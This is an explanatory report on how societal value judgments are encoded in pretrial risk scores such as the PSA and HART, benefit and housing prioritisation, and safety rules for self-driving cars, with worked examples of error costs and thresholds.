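# Societal values in AI systems for criminal justice, benefit allocation and driving: how they are elicited, encoded, measured and disclosed

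## How value judgments enter a decision system

Courts, welfare agencies and car companies use software to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial, whose benefit claim to check and how much room to leave someone on the road. A decision system is the software plus the rules and people that turn its output into a decision about someone. Many such systems produce a risk score, a number or category that represents the estimated chance of an outcome such as a missed court date. Better data can improve that estimate, but data alone cannot settle how high the chance must be before a court may jail someone. That is a value judgment, a choice about what is good, fair or acceptable. Value alignment is the degree to which a system's decisions and effects fit a stated set of values held by stated people.

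Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant outright, impose conditions such as supervision, set money bail or order detention until trial. The law presumes the defendant innocent throughout. Over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools, such as the Public Safety Assessment, in these decisions, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

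In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions reviews claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, when it thinks they may be incorrect. It is testing a model that picks the claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month before that report, the government stated in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible, and the distinction between reviews and fraud investigations matters because a mistaken review harms a claimant less than a mistaken fraud investigation.

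A self-driving car behind a cyclist on a two-lane road can wait, squeeze past, or cross the centre line to give the cyclist room, at some risk to oncoming traffic. The software trades the cyclist's safety against other people's safety and time, even though nobody gives the cyclist a score.

### From the purpose to the weights

People encode a value judgment when they turn it into a target, input, weight, threshold, constraint or rule. Before that, someone has decided to build the system. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, urge technologists to ask whether to develop a technology at all while they still have room to choose. The fair comparison is with what would happen without the system, which for pretrial release is the judge's own discretion. For American housing vouchers, it is a set of priority categories that, according to research cited by Liu and colleagues,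 reflect a loose mix of ideas about who deserves help, has local ties or is ill. Deciding not to build therefore leaves older value judgments in place. But building a model to ration scarce help can mean taking the scarcity for granted, since the model does nothing to reduce it.

The next value judgment is the choice of outcome that the software predicts or pursues. Courts care about crime, but the records they have are of arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that American police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor ones like drug use, so a model trained on arrests can overstate the risk that minorities pose. They see no easy solution, though predicting only arrests for violent crime may reduce the distortion. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), in *Machine Learning Risk Assessment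 at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, used arrests knowing that they would miss many incidents, because unreported violence leaves no official record.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to screen calls about alleged child neglect, has a stranger target. It estimates the chance that the county itself will remove the child from home within two years. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit from the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that the tool informs the same decisions that are later used to measure its accuracy. The choice of target matters just as much in driving. A car designed only to arrive quickly and avoid collisions gives no weight to whether it frightens a cyclist.

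Value judgments can also enter through the choice of inputs. The Allegheny data held roughly 800 variables, including jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records. The tool's creators called one cut-off for selecting variables "rather arbitrary", though it could have determined whether a family's diagnoses or past use of public benefits affected its score. Some of the chosen inputs are facts a family can never change.

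Excluding an input is as much a value judgment as including it. In Broward County, Florida, women who scored seven on COMPAS, a widely used reoffending score, reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a score that ignores gender treats women too harshly, and Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools for this reason. Others have put equal treatment first. When the Salient Factor Score was introduced in the 1970s as a risk score for American federal parole guidelines, the prevailing opinion was that it was unfair to consider race, gender or age in parole and sentencing, according to Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*.

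Weights set how much each input or goal counts. In older benefit systems, people wrote the rules by hand. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) traces the typical failures of such systems in Florida, Texas and California to miscoded rules and distorted policy, with no statistical learning involved. In newer systems, an algorithm derives the weights from data, and designers exercise their judgment by choosing what the algorithm optimizes. They usually choose predictive accuracy, which, according to the same typology, is not itself the goal of public administration.

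### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a person it wrongly fails to flag. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 100 would commit a crime if released.

| | Would commit a crime | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 60 (true positives) | 140 (false positives) | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 800 |
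| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The score classifies 820 people correctly. A rule that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the score is worth having. If a missed crime and a needless detention each count as one unit of harm, detaining everyone flagged causes 180 units and releasing everybody causes 100, so the court should drop the score. If a missed crime counts as ten units, detaining everyone flagged causes 540 (140 plus 40 times ten) and releasing everybody causes 1,000. Whether to use the score therefore depends on how much worse a missed crime is judged to be than a needless detention.

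Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, faced this choice with its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). The tool forecasts whether an arrested suspect will commit a serious offence (high risk), a lesser offence (moderate risk) or no offence (low risk) within two years. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Durham's head of criminal justice said the worst error would be to forecast low risk for someone who went on to commit a serious offence. The developers tuned the model to avoid this error. In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, Urwin (2016) checked the result on 14,882 custody events from 2013. In 108 of them, a suspect forecast as low risk went on to commit a serious offence, and in 332, a suspect forecast as high risk committed no offence.

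That let the force say that a low forecast was 98% safe from the worst error. But in the same check, the model had placed 47% of the suspects who did commit a serious offence in the moderate or low group, which matters to future victims. Only 34% of its high-risk forecasts came true, which matters to suspects given that label.

### The threshold

The threshold is the score at which the recommended action changes. A short calculation ties it to the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a crime if released, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and count correct decisions as costless. Detention is a mistake only if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of release is p × C_FN. Detention is therefore the cheaper choice when

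p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed crime and a needless detention are equally bad, the threshold for detention is a 50% chance of crime. If a missed crime is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. A judge who accepts that ratio must be willing to jail people who have about a 91% chance of committing no crime.

The rule also works backwards, so any threshold in use implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone chose it. Berk, Bleich and colleagues (2014) note in *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* that a threshold of 0.75 implies that a needless detention is three times as bad as a missed court date.

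People can also disagree about what counts as a harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a version in which every detention does harm, including the detention of someone who would have offended. The risk threshold for detention then equals the harm of a detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If that benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 50%, whereas the simpler rule with a two-to-one ratio gives 33%.

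The derivation assumes that an error is equally bad whoever suffers it and that the decision-maker is neutral about risk, but neither assumption has to hold. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, notes that a decision-maker might be averse to risk, give priority to the worst off, or care about what people deserve. A single threshold also tends to produce different error rates in groups with different base rates (how common the outcome is in each group), which is one source of the conflicts between fairness measures. Some people reject weighing the harms of errors against each other at all. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) explains that on many accounts of rights, an individual's claim can't simply be weighed against the general good. Someone who thinks it wrong to jail a person because of a forecast will not assign C_FP any value, however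 large.

*Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) raises the question of who should set the cost ratio. It warns of a standing incentive to intervene too much, because the many small harms of over-intervention fall on separate individuals, while the whole community feels one large failure. In Durham, Urwin writes, the cost ratios were "decided by the organisation". For the domestic violence forecasts, Berk and colleagues relied on the view of "many stakeholders" that releasing a violent offender is far worse than a needless detention. They estimated that magistrates who followed the forecasts could cut re-arrests for domestic violence among released defendants from about 20% to 10%. That figure leaves out the people who would be detained needlessly, and a court that weighed the errors differently would want to know how many there would be before using the forecasts.

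### The action and the override

A score has no effect until someone decides what action it triggers. The milder the action, the less harm a false positive does, and the lower the threshold can defensibly be. A score good enough to trigger a paperwork check may therefore be far too weak to justify stopping a payment. Berk and colleagues reported that the jurisdiction had not yet decided what to do with people forecast as high risk, and was considering diversion programmes as well as jail.

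Allegheny County's rules show how much such details can matter. If anyone in the household scores 18 or more out of 20 and the call involves a child under 16, staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. In a hypothetical example from the ACLU, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The call concerns the five-year-old, who has the lowest score, but the eldest child's score puts the whole family in the high-risk group. According to the audit, this method labels 33% of Black households and 20% of other households as high risk.

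The scope for human override also reflects values. In Allegheny, a low score brings only a recommendation not to investigate, so staff can override the default more easily to intervene than to avoid intervening. HART's forecasts are advisory. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports early results in which custody officers made their own predictions alongside the model. They agreed with it only 55.5% of the time, so the right to overrule it is a large part of how the system works.

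### Whose values count

If the ratio should reflect what the public thinks, someone has to find out what that is. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, split the work into three tasks:

- **Identification** establishes which values matter in a given setting. Ready-made lists of basic human values are too generic for this, and workshops that draw values out of participants usually involve few people.
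- **Estimation** establishes how each person ranks those values. Questionnaires tend to collect hypothetical answers, while behaviour often leaves the underlying values implicit.
- **Aggregation** combines the individual rankings into one. It can stay close to the majority, or it can minimize the distance to the person who is furthest from the result.

Combining people's answers into a single threshold requires another value judgment, even when the answers are honest and precise. Suppose three people are asked how many needless detentions are as bad as one missed crime, and they answer one, two and ten. Using the median answer sets the threshold for detention at a 33% risk of crime, while using the mean, about 4.3, sets it at 19%.

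Liscio and colleagues want to infer values from what people do and how they justify it, and to correct the result through reflection and debate. Gabriel argues that no such method can establish what a system ought to do, because people's conduct and beliefs can be mistaken, and that somebody must still choose whose conduct to learn from. Elicitation can still show what people accept, which is worth knowing in a democracy.

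Developers must also decide whom to ask about values. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's and take into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, a developer who wants no racial bias removes race from a hiring tool, but the tool then infers race from names and addresses. This is a failure of direct alignment because the tool does not do what the developer wanted. In another, a developer finds that his recommendation model is polarizing the users of a social network and keeps running it. The model does what he wants, so this is a failure of social alignment rather than direct alignment.

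The car and the cyclist fit this distinction well. The passenger and the manufacturer gain from a quick pass, while the cyclist, an affected third party who neither bought nor built the car, bears the risk. Public agencies are harder to classify because they are supposed to act for everyone. Yet the Department for Work and Pensions has committed to £14.6 billion of gross savings from fraud, error and debt by 2030–31, and a model that fully met this target could still put many honest claimants through reviews.

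Korinek and Balwit accept that no general method turns everyone's preferences into a complete and consistent ranking, so they ask only that a system respect the choices on which society broadly agrees. This standard is workable for identifying gross failures but gives little help in setting a threshold, because people who agree that preventing violence matters more than convenience may still disagree about whether it matters twice as much or ten times as much.

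An evaluation also has to cover more than the software. Osoba and colleagues argue for mapping and judging the whole chain of decisions in an institution, from policing to parole. In simulations they cite, predictive policing software that looks fair on its own sends police to places where they have already found crime. The police find more crime there, and the new records strengthen the software's next prediction of crime there.

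Another example is Allegheny, where staff overrode a more accurate model more often than its developers thought justified. According to research that the ACLU describes, staff decisions produced smaller racial disparities than strictly following the tool would have. Whether the overrides count as a failure or a correction therefore depends on whether one judges them by accuracy or by racial disparity. An audit of the code would have missed them.

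Anyone assessing one of these systems therefore needs evidence to answer four questions. How did values enter the system, and at which stage? Who decided, and did the people who bear the errors have a say? How can anyone measure how well the system's effects match the values it is meant to serve, whether by a formal alignment score or by counting who suffers which mistakes? Who can see the choices, and can the affected defendants, benefit claimants and cyclists see them?

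## Design documents of justice and benefit scores

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good place to find value judgments in writing because the points behind its scores are public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, developed the PSA in 2013 to inform pretrial release decisions. The *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, a manual from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that now helps courts use the tool, reports that researchers collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions. They could analyse only about half, because in the rest the records were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail. The PSA therefore reflects the behaviour of people whom courts released. A court that applies it to the kind of defendant judges used to detain has to assume that such people would have behaved similarly if released.

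### Nine factors and three outcomes

The PSA predicts three outcomes separately. A failure to appear is a missed hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or something similar. A new criminal arrest is any arrest during pretrial release, even one by citation or summons, and a new violent criminal arrest is an arrest for a violent offence in the same period. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each:

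| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
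| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

Software adds up each column and converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. On the court scale, 3 or 4 points become a score of 4, and only the maximum of 7 points becomes a 6. On the arrest scale, 9 to 13 points become a 6. For violence, the judge sees only a flag, which appears at 4 points out of 7. A defendant could check this arithmetic on paper, although Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, to avoid mistakes. It also requires every report to show the results for all nine factors.

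The designers set the points by how strongly each factor was related to each outcome, but they could not make every choice from the statistics alone. A pending charge adds 3 points to the arrest total, more than any kind of conviction, although it is an unproven accusation. A court with a strict view of the presumption of innocence might refuse to count it and accept some loss of accuracy. A missed hearing counts the same whether the defendant fled or forgot the date.

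Age is another example, because a defendant loses two arrest points on turning 23. In *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) call this cutoff arbitrary and object that the foundation published neither the data nor the statistical model behind the points. Without them, a defence lawyer can check that a client's points add up, but not whether a pending charge should add three points rather than two.

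Age is also the only demographic factor, since the designers left out race and gender. Leaving them out makes the tool less accurate. Faddoul and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky cases in which adding race would have improved the predictions, and they find that the violence score is harsher on women. They suggest including race and gender where the law allows, though they acknowledge that such distinctions are often illegal and always sensitive. Even without race as a factor, both six-point scores predicted outcomes better for white people than for Native Americans in Pennington County, South Dakota, according to Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025).

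### From a score to a recommendation

The first jurisdictions to use the PSA had a Decision-Making Framework that matched each combination of scores and charges to a recommendation, and each jurisdiction adapted the framework as it wished. In 2018, Arnold Ventures, which now manages the foundation, replaced the framework with a Release Conditions Matrix that applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells courts to keep detention and money bail out of the matrix and to stop automatically raising the level of release conditions for serious charges. It also advises against red and orange boxes, which could alarm judges about people even though most of them will succeed on release.

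Local officials fill in the boxes of the release conditions matrix. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* lists as essential participants representatives of the agencies involved, usually including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, pretrial and jail staff, police and victim services. Many places also involve people who have been through the system, but defendants otherwise depend on their lawyers to speak for them. The team has to draw its first matrix without knowing how local people with each score behave, because those data exist only once the tool is in use. It may use success rates from the places where researchers developed the PSA. The guide would extend monitoring beyond the highest-risk group only if resources allow.

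A hypothetical man of 22 is charged with felony theft. He has another charge pending, has a misdemeanour conviction that led to a jail sentence, and missed one hearing last year. He gets 1 court point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. The total of 4 points gives a score of 4. He gets 2 arrest points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 1 for the missed hearing and 2 for the jail sentence. The total of 9 points gives a score of 6. He has 2 violence points, so no flag appears.

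The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* prescribes a detention hearing for these scores, with maximum supervision if the judge releases him. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* prescribes weekly check-ins and does not list detention as an option. Both places would have scored him correctly, but they disagree about what to do with a man who has those scores. New Orleans uses the older kind of matrix.

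Other jurisdictions would treat him differently again. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) recommends against releasing a defendant who scores 6 on either scale if the charge makes the defendant eligible for detention, as his would. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework used in Dane County, Wisconsin, that recommended cash bail when either score was 5 or more. In California, Tuolumne County (2024) would have him check in with staff in person, and the court could add GPS or alcohol monitoring.

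If the man were a year older, his arrest score would fall to 5. New Orleans would then recommend releasing him under intensive supervision, while his level in Boone County would stay the same.

A score of 6 can also represent different risks. Boone County expects 70% of people with that arrest score to remain free of arrest, while Tuolumne County uses a rate of 47%, borrowed from the PSA's development sites. The estimated chance of an arrest is therefore 30% in Boone and 53% in Tuolumne. By the threshold formula, detaining people with a 30% risk makes sense only if a new arrest is at least 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention. At 53%, detention can make sense even if a needless detention is slightly worse than a new arrest. These are demanding conditions, because the arrests counted include a summons for a petty offence.

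A matrix also sets how much the risk of missing court counts relative to the risk of arrest. Earlier tools merged the two risks into one number, according to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, and the PSA's designers wanted to keep them apart. But the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's framework for Arizona sites (2015) added the two scores together, so someone with a court score of 2 and an arrest score of 5 was in the same band as someone with the scores reversed. New Orleans puts the first person one risk level higher than the second, giving arrest risk more weight than the risk of missing court. Current PSA rules forbid merging the scores into one, but any matrix still weighs one against the other.

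### Serious charges

The PSA estimates how likely an arrest is but does little to measure how serious the crime would be. A 30-year-old with no record who is charged with murder gets the lowest score on both scales. The violent charge adds two violence points, which is too few for a flag. New Jersey recommends against release for anyone charged with murder, regardless of score. It also raises the recommendation by one step for various other charges, a practice that courts should abandon according to the tool's own guidance.

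Faddoul and colleagues argue that these overrides defeat the purpose of an evidence-based tool. Someone who killed a spouse may pose no danger to anybody else, and a judge can see a murder charge without software. This criticism holds if the override is meant as a prediction. But a court might believe that even a small chance of another killing justifies more caution than a large chance of theft. Arrest data cannot refute that belief, because it is a judgment about how serious an error would be.

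New Jersey's officials have repeatedly changed what follows from a given score. The state's Attorney General compiled a list of gun cases in which defendants had modest scores and pretrial staff recommended release. In one, a man accused of pointing a handgun at his stepdaughter's boyfriend had scored 2 for risk of missing court and 3 for risk of a new arrest. The Attorney General's *Directive 2016-6 v2.0* lowered the score at which prosecutors should presume in favour of a warrant, rather than a summons, from 4 to 3. A 2022 law then required pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun offences, according to a directive from New Jersey Courts (2022). These changes did not alter how the PSA assigns points, so someone who read only its scoring tables would have missed them.

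### Putting a price on errors

The PSA's scoring tables include no figure for how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. Durham Constabulary did choose a cost ratio for HART, which sets how heavily one kind of error counts against another, because it most feared missing a future serious offender. HART is a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote on the forecast. Developers can build a cost ratio into such a model by giving serious cases more influence during training, which makes the trees vote "high risk" more often.

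In the custody records that Urwin examined, HART labelled about three harmless suspects high risk for every serious offender it labelled low risk. That ratio of errors depends on the cost ratio, but also on how common serious offences are and how well the model tells suspects apart.

An overcautious forecast could still harm a suspect. A moderate forecast could make a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a Durham programme that offered offenders an alternative to prosecution, and a mistaken high forecast could deny them that chance. The police decided how to weigh the two kinds of error on behalf of both suspects and future victims. In the domestic violence forecasts by Berk and colleagues, a wider group of stakeholders chose the ratio between the errors, on similar grounds.

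Researchers can also work out how heavily a harm must be weighted to justify an existing threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from 1,891 cases in Dane County to look for a better threshold for the PSA's violence flag, while limiting the chance that the new rule would do worse than the old one. Their method raised the threshold from 4 points to 6 when they gave violent crime a low enough weight, and kept it at 4 when they gave violent crime a high weight.

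### Ranking people for scarce help

Housing and benefit agencies often use scores to decide who comes first. Suppose an agency has one flat and three homeless households, with these hypothetical prospects:

| Household | Chance of being homeless in a year without the flat | Chance with the flat | Months waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 2 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 5 |
| C | 40% | 20% | 14 |

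Household A comes first if the agency ranks by need, because it is the worst off without help. Household B comes first if the agency ranks by expected gain, because the flat cuts its risk by 50 percentage points, compared with 20 for each of the others. Ranking by expected gain prevents the most homelessness, but it can pass over the people who are hardest to help. It also requires an estimate of what the help would achieve, which an ordinary risk score does not include. Household C comes first if the agency ranks by waiting time. Claimants can easily check that rule, and it treats their claims as equal, but it ignores urgency.

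Ranking claims by suspected overpayment selects people for investigation instead of help. The agency must still decide whether to prioritise finding incorrect claims or recovering money. One claim may have an 80% chance of containing a £100 error, and another a 20% chance of containing a £2,000 error. The first is more likely to be incorrect, but the second has a larger expected overpayment (£400 instead of £80), even though it is probably correct.

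After choosing an order of priority, an agency must decide how strictly to follow it. Moon and Guha (2026) compare two rules in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets help before anyone in the next. If the money runs out partway through a category, each of its members has an equal chance of getting help. Under weighted shares, each category receives a fixed portion of the budget.

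Suppose 100 families and 200 single adults need housing, and the city has 60 homes. Strict ranking in favour of families gives each family a 60% chance of a home and single adults none. If the city instead reserves 70% of the homes for families, they get 42 homes and a 42% chance each, while single adults get 18 homes and a 9% chance each. Under strict ranking, an increase in the number of families can also reduce single adults' chances. With 110 homes, all 100 families and ten single adults would get one, but if ten more families applied, they would take those ten single adults' homes. Under fixed shares, the new families would not change single adults' chances.

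Either rule can favour groups that it never mentions. Moon and Guha applied both to shelter figures from a large North American city in October 2024, dividing the population into refugee claimants and everyone else. Families had priority, and refugee claimants were more likely to be in families. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking gave claimants a 5.5% chance of a home and others a 4.4% chance, a relative advantage of 26%. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults, an arbitrary split, reduced that advantage to 13%.

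They argue that officials see the small absolute gap while people looking for housing feel the larger relative one, which tends to grow as housing becomes scarcer. They show that the relative gap can become arbitrarily large under strict ranking, but their formulas imply that this happens only when one group has almost nobody in the categories being served. In their housing example, the relative gap is widest when housing is scarcest, but it stays level while only families are getting homes. The formulas also cannot show which comparison people in shelters actually make.

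Weighted shares also have a drawback, since some homes go to people the city considers less vulnerable. Moon and Guha object to officials who treat efficient ranking as a way of doing more with less. They do not reject prioritization, and they accept that a lottery may be hard to defend when some people's needs are acute.

### When the record stands in for the outcome

Most of these scores predict a proxy, something agencies record that stands in for what they care about. The New Orleans and Tuolumne matrices label the PSA's second scale "new criminal activity", while the tool's makers now call it "new criminal arrest". The newer name is more accurate because the scale counts arrests, whether or not the person was guilty, and leaves out undetected crimes.

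Past investigations create a similar problem in benefits. Two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 claims, 50 of which contain an error. If the agency checks a random 40% of claims in the first neighbourhood and 10% in the second, and catches every error in them, it will find about 20 errors in the first and five in the second. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will estimate that errors are four times as common in the first neighbourhood, although the true rates are the same. If the agency follows the model, it will check the first neighbourhood even more. It could avoid this by training only on checked claims and continuing to check some claims at random, so that every kind of claimant appears in the data.

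Simple written rules can go wrong in a related way. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* gives the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone recorded as unemployed for more than six months. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it could exclude women on maternity leave if the agency records their leave as unemployment, which a reader couldn't tell from the rule alone.

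### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the general practice of basing decisions about individuals on machine-learning predictions of their futures. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems as case studies, and concluded that such systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. One reason they give is the use of proxies. Another is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because an official can know who is at risk without knowing what would help.

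The research behind the PSA's own guidance supports that second point. Court reminders, which can be sent to everyone without using a score, can improve appearance rates by roughly 30% to 50%, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. Studies of pretrial monitoring have generally found no useful reduction in arrests, and monitoring sometimes made results worse for low-risk people. A court could therefore identify the people most likely to be arrested and monitor them closely, but still prevent very little crime.

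Wang and colleagues also doubt that social outcomes are predictable enough to justify such decisions. Faddoul and colleagues estimate that the PSA gives a randomly chosen defendant who missed court a higher score than one who appeared about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A defendant can correct an error in his record, but he has little chance of proving that he differs from other people with the same record. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of showing that their systems do no harm.

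Defenders of prediction reply that officials without software make predictions too. American law allows detention only when no release conditions can give reasonable assurance against flight or serious crime, so a judge has to guess what the defendant will do. In a survey of judges cited by Faddoul and colleagues, 18% said that the presence of a defendant's family, friends or caseworker was extremely or very important to the decision. Those judges were probably making an implicit prediction about who would return to court. Judges do not have to write such predictions down, and the predictions are hard to test.

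The reply is strong for pretrial detention, where removing the score leaves the judge to make a less visible prediction. It does not show that accuracy should be the goal, or that a score improves on the judge. The reply is weaker for housing, because an agency can allocate homes by present need, waiting time or lottery without predicting anyone's future.

### From the documents to the courtroom

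Policy Research Associates found that in Pennington County, the PSA's arrest score distinguished people at lower risk from those at higher risk, but its court score did not. The PSA's documents present both six-point scales in the same way, so a county that read only the scoring tables would have had no reason to trust one score more than the other.

The documents also let judges ignore the scores, so readers cannot tell from a matrix how much it influences decisions. A San Francisco public defender told Faddoul and colleagues that judges there followed more than 90% of recommendations against release. This is one lawyer's account, and even an exact figure would not show the tool's effect, because the judges might have detained most of those defendants anyway. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research says the PSA is associated with better pretrial outcomes when courts combine it with other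 reforms, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the score.

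## Laws, standards and planning software for self-driving vehicles

Self-driving cars have no published table of points like the one a defendant can use to add up a PSA score on paper, so a cyclist cannot look up how much room a car's software will leave. Governments influence that distance through rules on how the car must behave. Engineers influence it through a cost function, a formula that scores every possible path so that the car can take the one with the lowest score. Companies also adjust the car's driving style, or train its software on recordings of human drivers.

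### German and European rules

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission, which published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. In unavoidable accidents, the rules forbid distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, or offsetting one victim against another. But they allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. These provisions are in tension, because a car programmed to injure fewer people will sometimes hit one person to spare two. The commission tried to reconcile them by arguing that such programming can lower everyone's risk in advance, when nobody knows who will be in an accident. This argument holds only if the risk falls for everyone, including people who never ride in such cars.

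In 2021, the German parliament passed a law requiring driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The law leaves open whether the car may count how many people each option would endanger.

The EU used almost the same words in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex). It added that the car must not put the lives of people inside it above those of people outside, and that it should take account of how vulnerable road users are. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the tests in the draft rules dealt mainly with other vehicles and did too little to check how a car behaves around pedestrians and cyclists in towns.

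In 2020, a European Commission expert group took a broader view in 20 recommendations with no legal force. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) explains that the group treated the unavoidable crash as an extreme case of managing risk. The Moral Machine, a well-known online survey about whom a car should spare, deals with such crashes. Managing risk also includes routine decisions, such as how much room to leave when overtaking a cyclist, which a ban on weighing people by age does not settle.

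### Choosing the British standard

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it. In deciding this, the secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The government published a draft in June 2026 and explained its reasoning in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). According to an earlier government paper, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Vehicle Certification Agency will consider the statement when authorising vehicles, as will the regulator that oversees them on the road.

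The Act gives the statement two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads should be safer than they would be without them. Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which recommend legal reforms to the British government, had considered three possible standards:

- **As safe as a competent and careful human driver.** This compares the car with a good driver, but somebody has to define one.
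- **As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident.** This depends on blame. A car might meet it while failing to avoid collisions that were legally the cyclist's fault.
- **Overall, safer than the average human driver.** The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and an overall improvement can hide a worse result for one group.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed that self-driving cars be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, 56% of respondents supported the proposal and 39% opposed it.

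The draft sets the lowest standard that the Act lets ministers choose. The department argues that this standard is already higher than that of average driving and matches the new UN rules. It says a stricter standard would delay the cars and any reduction in deaths and injuries they might bring. It also says nobody has defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one.

The last objection is weaker than it looks, because the department concedes that its own call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise definition for automated lane keeping, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Britain could adopt a similar definition, at the same level or higher. The arguments about delay and international alignment are stronger. Whether they justify the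 lower standard depends on how many injuries the delay would cause and how many a stricter standard would prevent, and the department estimates neither.

Some respondents thought the standard was not ambitious enough for machines that never get tired. The department cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. In the department's workshops, people accepted the careful and competent standard more readily once they understood that it was above average.

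### The ten principles

The draft turns the standard into ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
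8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate

Most of these describe behaviour because an examiner can test behaviour before a car goes on sale. The department rejected a numerical safety target, mainly because Britain will for some time have too few self-driving cars to check whether the target is met. It also left out explainability, which it wants to handle elsewhere.

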